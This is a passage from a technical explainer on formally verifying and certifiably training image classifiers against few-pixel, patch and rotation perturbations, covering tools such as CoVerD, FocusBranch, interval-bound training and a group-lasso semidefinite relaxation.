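The first condition describes the box of all valid images. The second describes a polytope, a solid with flat faces. It resembles the L1 ball, which limits the sum of absolute changes, but is stretched by different amounts in different directions. For colour images, δᵢ is the largest of the fractions for the pixel's three colour values.

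For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) with t = 1, the midpoint of (1, 0.4) and (0.6, 1) is (0.8, 0.7), which is outside the L0 ball because both pixels have changed. Each pixel has moved half of the way to white, so the fractions add up to 1 and the point lies on the edge of the ball's convex hull. The point (0.9, 0.9) lies outside the hull because its fractions, 0.75 and 0.83, add up to more than 1.

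An image in the L0 ball has at most t changed pixels, each with a fraction of at most 1, so it lies in both the box and the polytope. Both sets are convex, so their intersection is convex too and therefore contains the hull, which proves one half of the result.

The other half shows that the intersection lies inside the hull. A closed, bounded convex set is the convex hull of its extreme points, the points that are not midpoints between two other points of the set. So it is enough to show that every extreme point of the intersection belongs to the L0 ball. Suppose an extreme point has a pixel with a fraction strictly between 0 and 1.

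- If the fractions add up to less than t, the pixel can move slightly in either direction without leaving the intersection. The point is then the midpoint of the two results, so it was not extreme.
- If they add up to exactly t, a second pixel must also have a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, because t is a whole number. Raising one fraction while lowering the other by the same amount keeps the sum at t. The reverse change does too, so the point is again a midpoint.

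Every fraction at an extreme point is therefore 0 or 1. Since the fractions add up to at most t, at most t pixels have changed, and the point is in the L0 ball.

The theorem matters for verification because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. The function's value at any point of the hull is a weighted average of its values at points in the set, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those values. The top-t rule therefore gives the exact minimum over both the ball and its hull.

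A single pass of linear bounds can't distinguish the ball from its hull. If the pass succeeds, it proves the network robust on the whole hull. At t = 2, the hull includes images in which four pixels have each moved halfway to black or white. If the network misclassifies one of those images, the pass fails, even if no two-pixel attack exists. To avoid this, the verifier has to split the ball into pieces with smaller hulls.

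### Why nearly equal volumes give different bounds

The polytope alone might seem a good substitute for the hull because the two have almost the same volume. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the polytope's volume is tⁿ/n!. When t = 2, the hull's volume is (1 − n/2ⁿ) times the polytope's. For an MNIST image, where n = 784, the two volumes differ by less than one part in 10²³³.

Their bounds can still differ a lot. Suppose one pixel contributes 0.5, another 0.3 and the remaining 782 contribute 0.01 each, and let t = 2. The most that each set allows the attacker to subtract from the margin is:

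- 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 over the hull;
- 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 over the polytope;
- 0.5 + 0.3 + 782 × 0.01 = 8.62 over the box.

If the linear expression equals 0.9 at the original image, only the hull gives a certificate.

The polytope allows 1.0 because it limits only the sum of the fractions. One pixel can use the whole budget of 2 and move twice the distance to black or white, reaching a brightness that no image can have. Such points lie in narrow spikes that stick out of the box. The spikes have almost no volume in 784 dimensions, but a linear function over a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners are at the tips of the spikes.

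The polytope can give a worse bound than the box. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with three inputs whose contributions are 1.4, 3 and 11.55. At t = 2, the hull subtracts 14.55, the box 15.95 and the polytope 23.1. They compared the three bounds on real networks, with the attacker confined to randomly chosen sets of up to 200 pixels. The top-t rule never had a lower success rate than the box, and the box did better than the polytope for t above 4.

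### Covering designs

The same experiment suggests a way to make the top-t rule useful. The rule usually fails when the attacker can choose from all the pixels, but it often succeeds when the attacker can choose only from a smaller set. A verifier can therefore check many smaller sets, as long as every choice of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. Such a collection of sets is called a covering design, and each set is called a block.

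Suppose an image has six pixels and the attacker may change two. There are 15 pairs of pixels. Each pair lies in at least one of the blocks {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, so three successful checks are enough instead of 15. If the check on {3, 4, 5, 6} fails, the verifier can cover that block's six pairs with the smaller blocks {3, 4, 5}, {3, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6} and check those.

Larger blocks reduce the number of checks but make each one harder to pass. A block of k pixels contains C(k, t) sets of t pixels, so a design for MNIST needs at least C(784, t)/C(k, t) blocks. For t = 5, this is at least 157 million blocks of 20 pixels, 1.15 million blocks of 50 pixels or 32,000 blocks of 100 pixels. The running time depends on how large the blocks can be before the bounds become too loose.

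### Calzone and CoVerD

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen introduced Calzone, a complete verifier built on covering designs, in 2023. It checks each block of pixels with GPUPoly, which computes DeepPoly's linear bounds on graphics processors. GPUPoly accepts only boxes, so Calzone lets every pixel in the block vary between 0 and 1 and fixes the rest. When a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks and checks those the same way. If a block of exactly t pixels fails, Calzone passes it to a mixed-integer solver, which finds either a proof or an attack.

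Calzone chooses the block sizes before it starts. It samples blocks of each size to estimate how often they pass and how long a check takes, then uses dynamic programming to find the sequence of sizes with the lowest expected running time.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, a faster successor. The blocks in its first covering may differ in size. CoVerD predicts the distribution of block sizes in several candidate coverings and picks the covering it estimates will require the least computation.

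Both tools prove more than they need to, because a box over a block of 50 pixels lets the attacker change all 50 at once, while the threat model allows only t changes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box calculation inside GPUPoly with the top-t rule, so that CoVerD checks only attacks on up to t pixels of each block. Larger blocks then pass verification, so fewer blocks are needed.

They compared the two versions on eight networks, using the largest t that earlier work had tried for each. Each verifier ran on eight GPUs with a limit of five hours per image. On the robust images, the top-t rule made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These ratios leave out images on which the original version timed out in every run, so they understate the gain on the hardest cases. For example, on one MNIST image at t = 5, the original version timed out in all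 three runs, while the new version finished in about 73 minutes. The top-t rule sometimes made CoVerD slower, but only on cases that both versions finished within minutes.

### FocusBranch

In CoVerD, every block must contain all t changed pixels. When only small blocks pass, CoVerD needs a very large number of checks. Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, can also work with partial information about where the changes are.

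FocusBranch divides the L0 ball into overlapping pieces that Deng and colleagues call nodes. A node has a focus set S of pixels and a level l, and it covers every attack that changes at most t − l pixels outside S. A covered attack that uses all t changes therefore makes at least l of them inside S. For example, if t = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, the node covers an attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, which changes two pixels outside S, but not an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes three.

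A single proof at a low level can cover billions of attacks. Suppose t = 5 and the focus set is one MNIST pixel with l = 1. A proof for this node covers that pixel together with any four others, or about 1.55 × 10¹⁰ sets of five pixels. There are only 784 such nodes, and if they all pass, the image is robust for t = 5.

#### Two kinds of branching

FocusBranch has two ways to split a node that fails. If the focus set has more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers it with smaller sets that together contain every l-pixel subset. In the example above, {1, 3, 7, 8} splits into {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, still at level 2. This is the covering-design step from Calzone, except that it only has to cover subsets of l pixels instead of t.

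If the focus set has exactly l pixels, no smaller set can be used, so FocusBranch adds one pixel and raises the level by one. In an image with eight pixels, the node with focus set {1, 3} at level 2 splits into six nodes at level 3, one for each remaining pixel.

This second kind of branching can also remove nodes without checking them. Suppose FocusBranch has proved the level-1 node for pixel 1 but not the nodes for pixels 2 and 3. The proof for pixel 1 covers every attack that includes that pixel, so FocusBranch can skip the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} and check only {2, 3}. In general, FocusBranch skips a new node if it has proved any node at the previous level whose focus set is contained in the new node's focus set.

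#### The bound for a node

FocusBranch changes the top-t rule slightly for a node. It takes the l largest contributions from inside the focus set, then the t − l largest from all remaining pixels, inside or outside the set. Deng and colleagues prove that this gives the exact minimum of a linear function over the node. They start from any best attack, swap its pixels one at a time for the ones the rule selects, and show that no swap makes the attack weaker.

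Take the same node with t = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, and suppose the contributions are as follows.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Over the whole L0 ball, the attacker would change pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and lower the margin by 3.0. The node requires two changes inside S, where changing pixels 1 and 7 lowers the margin most. The attacker makes the other two changes at pixels 2 and 4, so the margin drops by only 2.2. FocusBranch applies the same rule when it computes the intervals for the hidden neurons. Narrower intervals allow tighter linear bounds on the ReLUs, which further improve the final bound.

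The rule includes two earlier methods as special cases. At level 0, the node is the whole ball and the bound is the ordinary top-t rule. At level t, every changed pixel must lie in the focus set, as in CoVerD with the top-t rule.

#### The planner and the fallback

The best starting level depends on the network and the image. A low level has few nodes, but they may all fail. Before starting, FocusBranch samples nodes of many sizes at every level and records how often they pass and how long they take. For each possible starting level, it then uses dynamic programming to find the best sequence of focus-set sizes. It adds the expected time for the later levels and picks the plan with the lowest expected total time.

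If a node at level t has a focus set of exactly t pixels and still fails, neither kind of branching applies. FocusBranch then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with only those t pixels free to vary. This fallback makes the method complete if the solver is complete. FocusBranch called the solver in only 206 of the 2,799 cases it verified.

Deng and colleagues also tried a mixed-integer solver on the whole problem. The solver verified 1,245 cases on fully connected networks, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch, and none on convolutional networks.

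### How far the proofs reach

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. They used the first 100 images for eleven of the networks and ten for the other two. They ran it on four graphics processors, with a limit of 30 minutes per case, or an hour for the largest network.

They first removed every image with a known attack within the budget. The remaining cases are candidates, and the percentages below are shares of these candidates, so they are higher than certified accuracies. Some candidates may still be vulnerable to an undiscovered attack. The table covers the eleven networks they tested at every budget.

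| t | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with the top-t rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 (100%) | 940 (100%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

The original CoVerD verified 100 candidates at t = 5. All three tools can verify any robust image given enough time, so they differ only in speed.

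The results at t = 6 vary widely between networks. FocusBranch verified 55 of 62 candidates on one MNIST network but only 4 of 47 on a Fashion-MNIST network. Five of the six fully connected networks were trained to resist L0 attacks, which makes them easier to verify. One of these five is a retrained copy of the sixth, and at t = 6 FocusBranch verified 29 of 60 candidates on the copy and 13 of 59 on the original.

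Some of FocusBranch's lead comes from processing nodes in large batches, which CoVerD does not do. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests at t = 5 and 6, together with those of the two remaining networks at t = 3, on a single processor without batching or parallel work. FocusBranch then verified 432 cases, and CoVerD with the top-t rule verified 352. FocusBranch was still well ahead on fully connected networks, with 292 against 197, but verified slightly fewer cases on convolutional networks, with 140 against 155. The new kinds of nodes thus clearly help on fully connected networks, while the gain on convolutional ones comes mainly from batching.

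Small differences in these counts mean little. On one network at t = 5, FocusBranch verified 15 cases and CoVerD with the top-t rule verified 18. In a second run with the same settings, FocusBranch verified 18 and CoVerD verified 12. Deng and colleagues attribute the change to small variations in the timings that both tools use to plan their work.

Another test shows that both kinds of branching are useful. On a fully connected network with 70 candidates at t = 5, the full method verified 61. A version that always started at level 0 verified 49, and one that always started at level t verified 56.

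### What limits colour images and larger networks

The evidence for CIFAR-10 is limited. Deng and colleagues tested one network on ten images at t = 3. The network misclassified one image, and four others had known attacks. FocusBranch verified four of the remaining five, three in a little over two minutes each and one in about 13 minutes. It reached the 30-minute limit on the fifth.

The fifth image is also robust. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen had tested the same network and images with a five-hour limit and eight graphics processors, and verified all five. The hardest took more than two and a half hours. The exact robust accuracy at t = 3 is therefore 50% for these ten images, but ten are too few to estimate the network's accuracy on the full test set.

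On CIFAR-10, loose bounds are a bigger problem than the number of pixel sets. At t = 3 an image has about 178 million sets, only 2.2 times as many as an MNIST image, but each changed pixel gives the attacker three free values. Three pixels can therefore shift nine inputs by any amount, which widens the intervals of the hidden neurons and leaves more ReLUs uncertain. The linear bounds then fail to verify many nodes that are in fact robust, and FocusBranch has to rely on the much slower mixed-integer solver.

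Larger networks also have looser bounds, because the errors build up from layer to layer. The largest MNIST network tested had 34,688 neurons, while the others had fewer than 5,000. At t = 3, FocusBranch verified eight of that network's nine candidates, but took an average of 13 minutes for each. It took less than ten seconds for most of the smaller networks at the same budget.

A further problem with convolutional networks is that each neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the image, so a single change inside that window can shift its value a lot. The verifier computes each neuron's interval separately, so it can't use the fact that one changed pixel lies in only a few windows. If a node leaves even one change free to fall anywhere, the verifier must allow for a large shift at every such neuron. This is why FocusBranch's low-level nodes help convolutional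 networks so little, and why the planner almost always starts these networks at level t, where every change must lie inside the focus set. In a fully connected network, one free change usually has a much smaller effect because each neuron depends on all 784 pixels.

Tighter bounds for each node would help with all of these cases. FocusBranch bounds each ReLU with fixed lines, whereas α,β-CROWN tunes the lines' slopes by gradient ascent. Deng and colleagues note that this tuning could work with their nodes too, but it would make each one slower to check. On their smallest network, they tried α,β-CROWN in place of the mixed-integer solver for the final fallback, and it was ten times slower on average.

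## Verifying and training a network against a patch

A patch has only a few hundred possible positions in a small image, whereas a few scattered pixels can form trillions of combinations. A verifier can therefore check the patch positions one at a time, using the methods for the L-infinity ball. Success depends mostly on how tight the bounds are for the given network, so the first certified defence against patches trained its networks to suit the verifier.

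### One box for each position

If the patch's location is known, the perturbation set is a single box in which only the pixels inside the square can vary, so IBP can start from it directly. In the first layer, each pixel inside the square adds half the absolute value of its weight to the half-width of a neuron's interval, and the other pixels add nothing.

If the patch can go anywhere, the verifier repeats the calculation for all (m − n + 1)² positions and keeps the lowest margin bound for each rival class. Splitting the problem by position doesn't loosen the bounds, because the boxes together contain exactly the images the attacker can produce.

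A 2 × 2 patch fits in more positions than a 5 × 5 one, so it requires 729 boxes on MNIST instead of 576, and 961 on CIFAR-10 instead of 784. The number of positions also grows with the area of the image, so a 42 × 42 patch on a 224 × 224 photograph has 33,489.

Many studies avoid this computation by fixing the patch's position, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) notes that most defences and tests assume a fixed placement. The paper tests ten ready-made patches at every second pixel position on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Such a test can show where known patches do the most damage, but a certificate must also cover every other pattern that could fill the square.

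### The largest window sum

A linear function does not need a separate calculation for each position. As in the top-t rule for few-pixel changes, let dᵢ be the most that pixel i can lower the function by turning black or white. A patch gives the attacker the contributions of all the pixels in one square. The minimum over every position and every filling is therefore

(value at the original image) − (largest sum of dᵢ over any n × n square).

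Running totals give all of these sums for a few additions per position.

Suppose a 3 × 3 image has contributions of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 in the top row, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 in the middle row, and 0, 0.1 and 0.5 in the bottom row. The four 2 × 2 squares have sums of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. If the function is a lower bound on the margin and equals 1.0 at the original image, its minimum over all 2 × 2 patches is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is positive, so the image is certified. An attacker who could change any four pixels could lower the function by 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2, and the certificate would fail.

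A verifier could apply this rule at every layer and cover all positions in one pass through the network. The bounds would be looser, however, because each neuron would get the interval for its own worst square, even though the patch can be in only one place.

For example, a one-pixel patch can cover either pixel of a white two-pixel image, (1, 1). Two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the margin is h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. If the verifier handles both positions together, each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, and the interval lower bound on the margin is −0.5. If it checks the positions separately, one neuron stays at 1 each time, and the bound is 0.5.

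Linear bounds would solve this small example because they keep track of the pixels, but they have the same problem in larger networks. The lines that enclose a ReLU depend on the interval of its input, and merging the patch positions widens that interval. In a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, a 5 × 5 patch on an MNIST image can affect neurons at no more than 49 of the 676 filter locations, and the neurons elsewhere keep their exact values. With merged positions, every neuron in the layer can vary, which leaves many more ReLUs uncertain.

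To speed up training, Chiang and colleagues merged the intervals of neighbouring patch positions after the first layer, in blocks of 4 × 4 positions. For a convolutional MNIST network and 5 × 5 patches, training time fell from 16.3 to 10.2 hours, but certified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 38.3% and clean accuracy from 90.0% to 70.4%. The final check still covered every position separately, so the drop in accuracy came from training on looser bounds.

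### The first certified defence

Chiang and colleagues turned to certificates after breaking two defences that clean up the image before classifying it. Hayes's digital watermarking (2018) masks dense regions where small pixel changes would strongly affect the classifier's error. Masking is a yes-or-no step, so gradients cannot pass through it. To attack it, Chiang and colleagues ran the defence normally but computed the gradient as if masking left the image unchanged. Local gradient smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues (2019), darkens pixels where brightness changes sharply between neighbours. Chiang and colleagues broke this defence by computing the gradient through the darkening step.

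Both attacks worked on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 59.3% to 15.6% for digital watermarking and from 22.1% to 0.5% for smoothing. In the same setting, a network trained with interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 24.9%, which no attack can reduce.

#### The certificate and the loss

The certificate is the position-by-position interval check. Chiang and colleagues tightened it by merging the last layer with the subtraction of the two class scores, as Gowal and colleagues also did. Suppose a neuron feeds the true class with weight 2 and a rival class with weight 1.5. The margin depends on this neuron only through the difference, 0.5, but separate intervals for the two scores would count the neuron's uncertainty with a total weight of 3.5.

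If mⱼ is the lowest bound on the margin over rival j at any position, the training loss is

log(1 + the sum of exp(−mⱼ) over the nine rivals).

The loss is close to zero when all nine bounds are well above zero, and it grows quickly when any of them is negative. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights so that the network classifies correctly and its interval bounds stay narrow. As in training for the L-infinity ball, the pixel intervals start at zero width and widen gradually, here over about the first 60% of training. Gowal and colleagues mixed this kind of loss with an ordinary one, but Chiang and colleagues left out the ordinary loss because it did not improve their certificates.

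#### Training on a few positions

Computing the loss exactly requires passing hundreds of boxes through the network for every training image. Random-patch training uses only a small random sample of patch positions at each step.

Guided-patch training is designed to choose more useful patch positions. Only the lowest bound for each rival class affects the loss, so at most one position per class matters. A second network, a U-net, takes an image and outputs a map of predicted margins for every position and class. The method then samples one position for each of the ten classes, favouring positions with low predicted margins, and uses the bounds it computes there to correct the U-net's predictions.

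These shortcuts affect only the training, and Chiang and colleagues always checked every position for the final certificate. The table gives their results for a network with four convolutional layers against 5 × 5 patches. Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, and times are in hours on one graphics processor.

| Positions per training step | MNIST | Time | CIFAR-10 | Time |
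|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.0% / 59.7% | 65.2 | 34.0% / 25.0% | 74.4 |
| 10, guided | 94.0% / 53.2% | 3.4 | 36.1% / 23.0% | 3.9 |
| 10, random | 94.8% / 50.4% | 0.6 | 38.4% / 21.9% | 1.0 |
| 5, random | 94.9% / 42.0% | 0.5 | 37.8% / 19.6% | 0.9 |
| 1, random | 96.8% / 24.8% | 0.4 | 42.7% / 11.0% | 0.6 |

Training on ten random positions gives most of the benefit of training on all of them with about a hundredth of the computation, and the time saved can be used to train a larger network. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training their largest CIFAR-10 network on all positions would take almost 15 days, whereas 20 random positions took about 15 hours. The large network certified 30.3% of images against 5 × 5 patches, more than any of the small networks trained on every position.

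Chiang and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their conclusion that guided training consistently beats random training by a small margin. On the large network with 20 positions, guided training scored 51.9% against random training's 50.8% for 2 × 2 patches, but 29.6% against 30.3% for 5 × 5 patches.

#### Results by patch size

The next table shows how much harder it is to defend against the larger patch. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The small networks trained on all patch positions, and the large one trained on 20.

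| Network | 2 × 2 patch | 5 × 5 patch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.5% / 91.5% | 94.0% / 62.0% |
| MNIST, four convolutional layers | 98.5% / 91.6% | 90.0% / 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 50.8% / 35.5% | 31.1% / 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 52.4% / 42.6% | 35.5% / 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 49.6% / 41.6% | 34.0% / 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65.8% / 51.9% | 47.8% / 30.3% |

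On MNIST, training for certificates against 2 × 2 patches barely lowers clean accuracy, which is about 98.4% for ordinary networks of the same kind. The drop is much larger on CIFAR-10, where the large network has a clean accuracy of about 89% after ordinary training. Training it for certificates lowers that by 23 percentage points for 2 × 2 patches and 41 points for 5 × 5 patches.

A better verifier would recover little of this loss. Chiang and colleagues attacked some of the trained networks on 400 random images. With 5 × 5 patches, accuracy under attack was 66.1% on MNIST and 29.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with certified accuracies of 62.0% and 24.9%. Apart from sampling error, the true robust accuracy must lie between the two figures, so tighter bounds could add only about four points to certified accuracy. Any larger improvement would require networks that are more accurate and more robust.

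#### Other patch shapes

Chiang and colleagues also tested shapes that do not fit inside the certified square. They used networks trained only on squares and computed new certificates for each shape. Some of their rectangles had slightly more pixels than the square, and each figure for rectangles is the worst result among several proportions.

| Dataset and pixel count | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
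|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 pixels | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| MNIST, 25 pixels | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 pixels | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

Robustness carried over well to diamonds and parallelograms, which overlap heavily with the square, but badly to lines on MNIST, where certified accuracy fell by 27 points at 25 pixels. A line that long nearly spans the 28-pixel-wide image, so it can cross several pen strokes that a compact square could not reach at once.

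### Why train with the verifier

A network can be robust in practice even when no available verifier can prove it. The clearest evidence comes from L-infinity perturbations, for which Li and colleagues ran 17 verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 networks. They used 100 test images, ε = 8/255 and a limit of 60 seconds per image. They trained one copy of their largest network, which had about 200,000 neurons, against PGD attacks and another on a mixture of interval and linear bounds.

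| Training of the largest network | Clean | Under PGD | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against PGD attacks | 66% | 41% | 0% |
| On the verifier's bounds | 46% | 31% | 28% |

The PGD-trained copy classified more images correctly under attack, but none of the 17 verifiers could certify any images on it. On the copy trained with the verifier, plain IBP certified 28% of images, close to the 31% upper limit set by the attack. Training with the verifier therefore makes sense if the goal is a proof, but PGD training is preferable if only accuracy against known attacks matters.

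Li and colleagues found that a network trained for one kind of certificate often does badly under another, because each verifier relies on a different property of the network. Linear bounds, for instance, need a network with few uncertain ReLUs, whereas a voting classifier needs a base network that stays accurate on altered images.

According to Li and colleagues, training on tighter bounds does not reliably produce more certifiable networks, and IBP gives some of the best results even though its bounds are the loosest. One conjecture is that tighter bounds make the loss change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes gradient descent less effective. Researchers do not yet have a full theoretical explanation.

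Tuning also has a large effect. *CTBench*, a benchmark of certified training, systematically tuned existing training methods, and almost all of them beat their published results. Chiang and colleagues' 2020 figures may therefore understate what interval training could do against patches today.

### Treating the position as an unknown

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, verify existing networks without checking the positions one by one. They divide the image into fixed, non-overlapping groups of pixels. The attacker chooses up to k groups and changes each by at most ε in L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The verifier solves a single optimisation problem in which the choice of groups is one of the unknowns.

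The problem is to maximise a rival's score minus the true class's score. If the maximum is not positive, the attacker cannot make the rival win. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem hard. Semidefinite programming avoids this by treating each product as a separate unknown. Let v be a list containing the number 1, every pixel and every neuron, and let P = vvᵀ be the table of all products of two entries. The ReLU conditions are linear in the entries of P. A table of this form must be positive semidefinite (wᵀPw is never negative for any vector w) and have rank one (every row is a multiple of a single row). Nakagawa and colleagues drop the rank condition. The remaining problem also allows solutions that the network cannot produce, so its maximum may be too high but never too low, and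 a certificate from it is sound.

The choice of groups still requires a variable for each group that is 1 if the attacker changes the group and 0 if not. A solver can handle these variables by branching, but this is slow. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore replace the choice with one of three convex conditions:

- **Full-group:** the change in every group has an L2 norm of at most ε.
- **L2:** the change to the whole image has an L2 norm of at most kε.
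- **Group-lasso:** the L2 norms of the changes in all the groups add up to at most kε.

All three sets contain every real attack. In an attack on k groups, each group's change has norm at most ε, so the norms sum to at most kε. By the triangle inequality, the L2 norm of the whole change is at most the sum of the groups' norms, so the group-lasso set lies inside the L2 set. The full-group set has no fixed relation to the other two for general k.

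For k = 1, all the sets are nested. In an image with two groups of one pixel each, the attacker can change either pixel by up to ε, so the possible changes form a cross. The group-lasso set is the diamond whose corners are the tips of the cross, the L2 set is the circle around the diamond, and the full-group set is the square around the circle. The diamond is the convex hull of the cross, so no convex set can enclose the attacks more tightly. For k = 1, the same is true of the group-lasso set with larger groups if one ignores the limits on pixel values.

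### The 0.34% gap

Nakagawa and colleagues measured how much each relaxation raises the maximum compared with the exact problem, which keeps the exact choice of groups. They shrank MNIST images to 5 × 5 pixels and used a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, k = 1, ε = 0.1 and 50 test images. The average increase was 0.34% for group-lasso, 20.76% for L2 and 92.82% for full-group. Across four small networks, solving the exact problem took between 7 and 116 seconds, while group-lasso took less than a tenth of a second.

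These figures show that group-lasso handles the choice of groups well, but they do not measure the verifier's total looseness, because both sides of the comparison drop the rank condition and so approximate the network.

The speed advantage is also less impressive than it looks. Nakagawa and colleagues' rule for dividing the pixels splits a 5 × 5 image into four 2 × 2 groups and one group of nine leftover pixels. A verifier could find the exact answer by solving five semidefinite programs, one for each group. This would probably take less than a second at the speeds they report for their relaxed programs.

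### Testing the 91% result

The main experiment used full-size MNIST images, groups of four pixels and k = 1. Nakagawa and colleagues tested an ordinary and a PGD-trained version of two networks on 100 images. FCNNa has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and FCNNb has three of 100. CROWN-IBP in the table is a mixture of interval and linear bounds that takes less computation.

| Method | FCNNa, ordinary, ε = 0.02 | FCNNa, PGD-trained, ε = 0.1 | FCNNb, ordinary, ε = 0.02 | FCNNb, PGD-trained, ε = 0.3 |
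|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-lasso | 86% | 91% | 69% | 69% |
| L2 | 86% | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| Full-group | 83% | 70% | 59% | 21% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 80% | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| CROWN | 79% | 47% | 84% | 4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 77% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

In the second column, which Nakagawa and colleagues emphasise, group-lasso verified 91% of the images and the earlier methods at most 70%, but the earlier methods were solving a harder problem. Eleven of the twelve figures for the earlier methods are identical to results in *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, the benchmark page that accompanies Li and colleagues' survey, and the twelfth differs by one point. Those results are for the L-infinity ball, in which the attacker can change all 784 pixels by up to ε each. The group-lasso figures are for an attacker who can change only four pixels, with a combined L2 norm of at most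 ε.

On the harder problem in the benchmark, a PGD attack reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained FCNNa to 71% on the 100 test images, so no verifier could have certified more than 71%. Mixed-integer programming certified 70%. The difference between 70% and 91% therefore comes almost entirely from the weaker attacker.

The last column has another inconsistency. Nakagawa and colleagues label it ε = 0.3, but its baseline figures match the benchmark's results for ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, the benchmark lists 0% for CROWN on this architecture.

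On the ordinary FCNNb, the earlier methods did better despite facing the stronger attacker. A change with an L2 norm of at most 0.02 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.02, so every attack on a group lies inside the L-infinity ball with the same ε. The 84% of images that CROWN certified are therefore also robust to the group attack, but group-lasso verified only 69%. At least 15 points of its shortfall come from loose bounds on the network, which a tighter description of the patch cannot fix. Nakagawa and colleagues argue that their method is most useful on difficult images with small margins, and the images that only group-lasso certified had much smaller margins than those that every method certified. The different attackers also affect this comparison, since an image with a small margin may be robust to a four-pixel change but not to a change across the whole image.

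#### How far the attack is from a patch

The group attack is also much weaker than the usual patch attack. An attacker needs an L2 norm of 2 to turn four black pixels white, which is 20 times the ε = 0.1 used for the 91% figure. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can change one pixel by 0.1 or all four by 0.05 each.

The fixed groups also leave out most patch positions. An MNIST image has 196 groups of 2 × 2 pixels, but a 2 × 2 patch has 729 possible positions. In the other 533, the patch overlaps two or four groups. A certificate with k = 4 would cover all of these positions, but it would also have to cover attacks on any four separate groups.

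Each verified image is proven robust against only one specified rival class. Certified accuracy requires a proof against all nine, so the 91% is not a certified accuracy, which would probably be lower.

#### Checking the 196 groups one by one

Nakagawa and colleagues do not report running the obvious baseline, which is to check each group separately. They call checking every position "computationally prohibitive" and say the computation required grows exponentially with the number of positions, but for a single patch it grows only in proportion to that number.

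The benchmark gives a rough idea of the time required. CROWN took about 0.01 seconds per image on both architectures, so it would take about two seconds for 196 groups and about seven for all 729 positions of a 2 × 2 patch. CROWN has a closed formula for L2 balls, and its bounds would be tighter than in the benchmark because only four pixels could vary. On the PGD-trained FCNNa, mixed-integer programming took 0.73 seconds for the whole L-infinity ball. At that speed, it would take less than two and a half minutes for all 196 groups and give an exact answer for each.

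A single optimisation problem has a clearer advantage when the attacker can change several groups at once. For k = 10, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose the groups, far too many to check separately. Here, group-lasso verified 80% of the images on the PGD-trained FCNNa, compared with 70% for full-group and 66% for L2. All these tests used small, fully connected networks, and Nakagawa and colleagues leave larger images, modern architectures and faster solvers to future work.

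## Verifying and training a network against rotation

A rotation attack varies only the angle, but each pixel of the rotated image is a different non-linear function of that angle. While a verifier for patches can start from boxes that describe the attack exactly, a verifier for rotation must first compute which values each pixel can take over a range of angles. Any looseness in this step adds to the looseness of the bounds inside the network, so most research on rotation has gone into describing the pixels more tightly or more quickly.

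Verifiers usually divide the range of angles into pieces and verify each piece separately. A range of ±30° can be divided into sixty pieces of 1° or ten pieces of 6°. Narrower pieces give tighter bounds on the pixel values but require more runs of the verifier.

### Bounding one operation at a time

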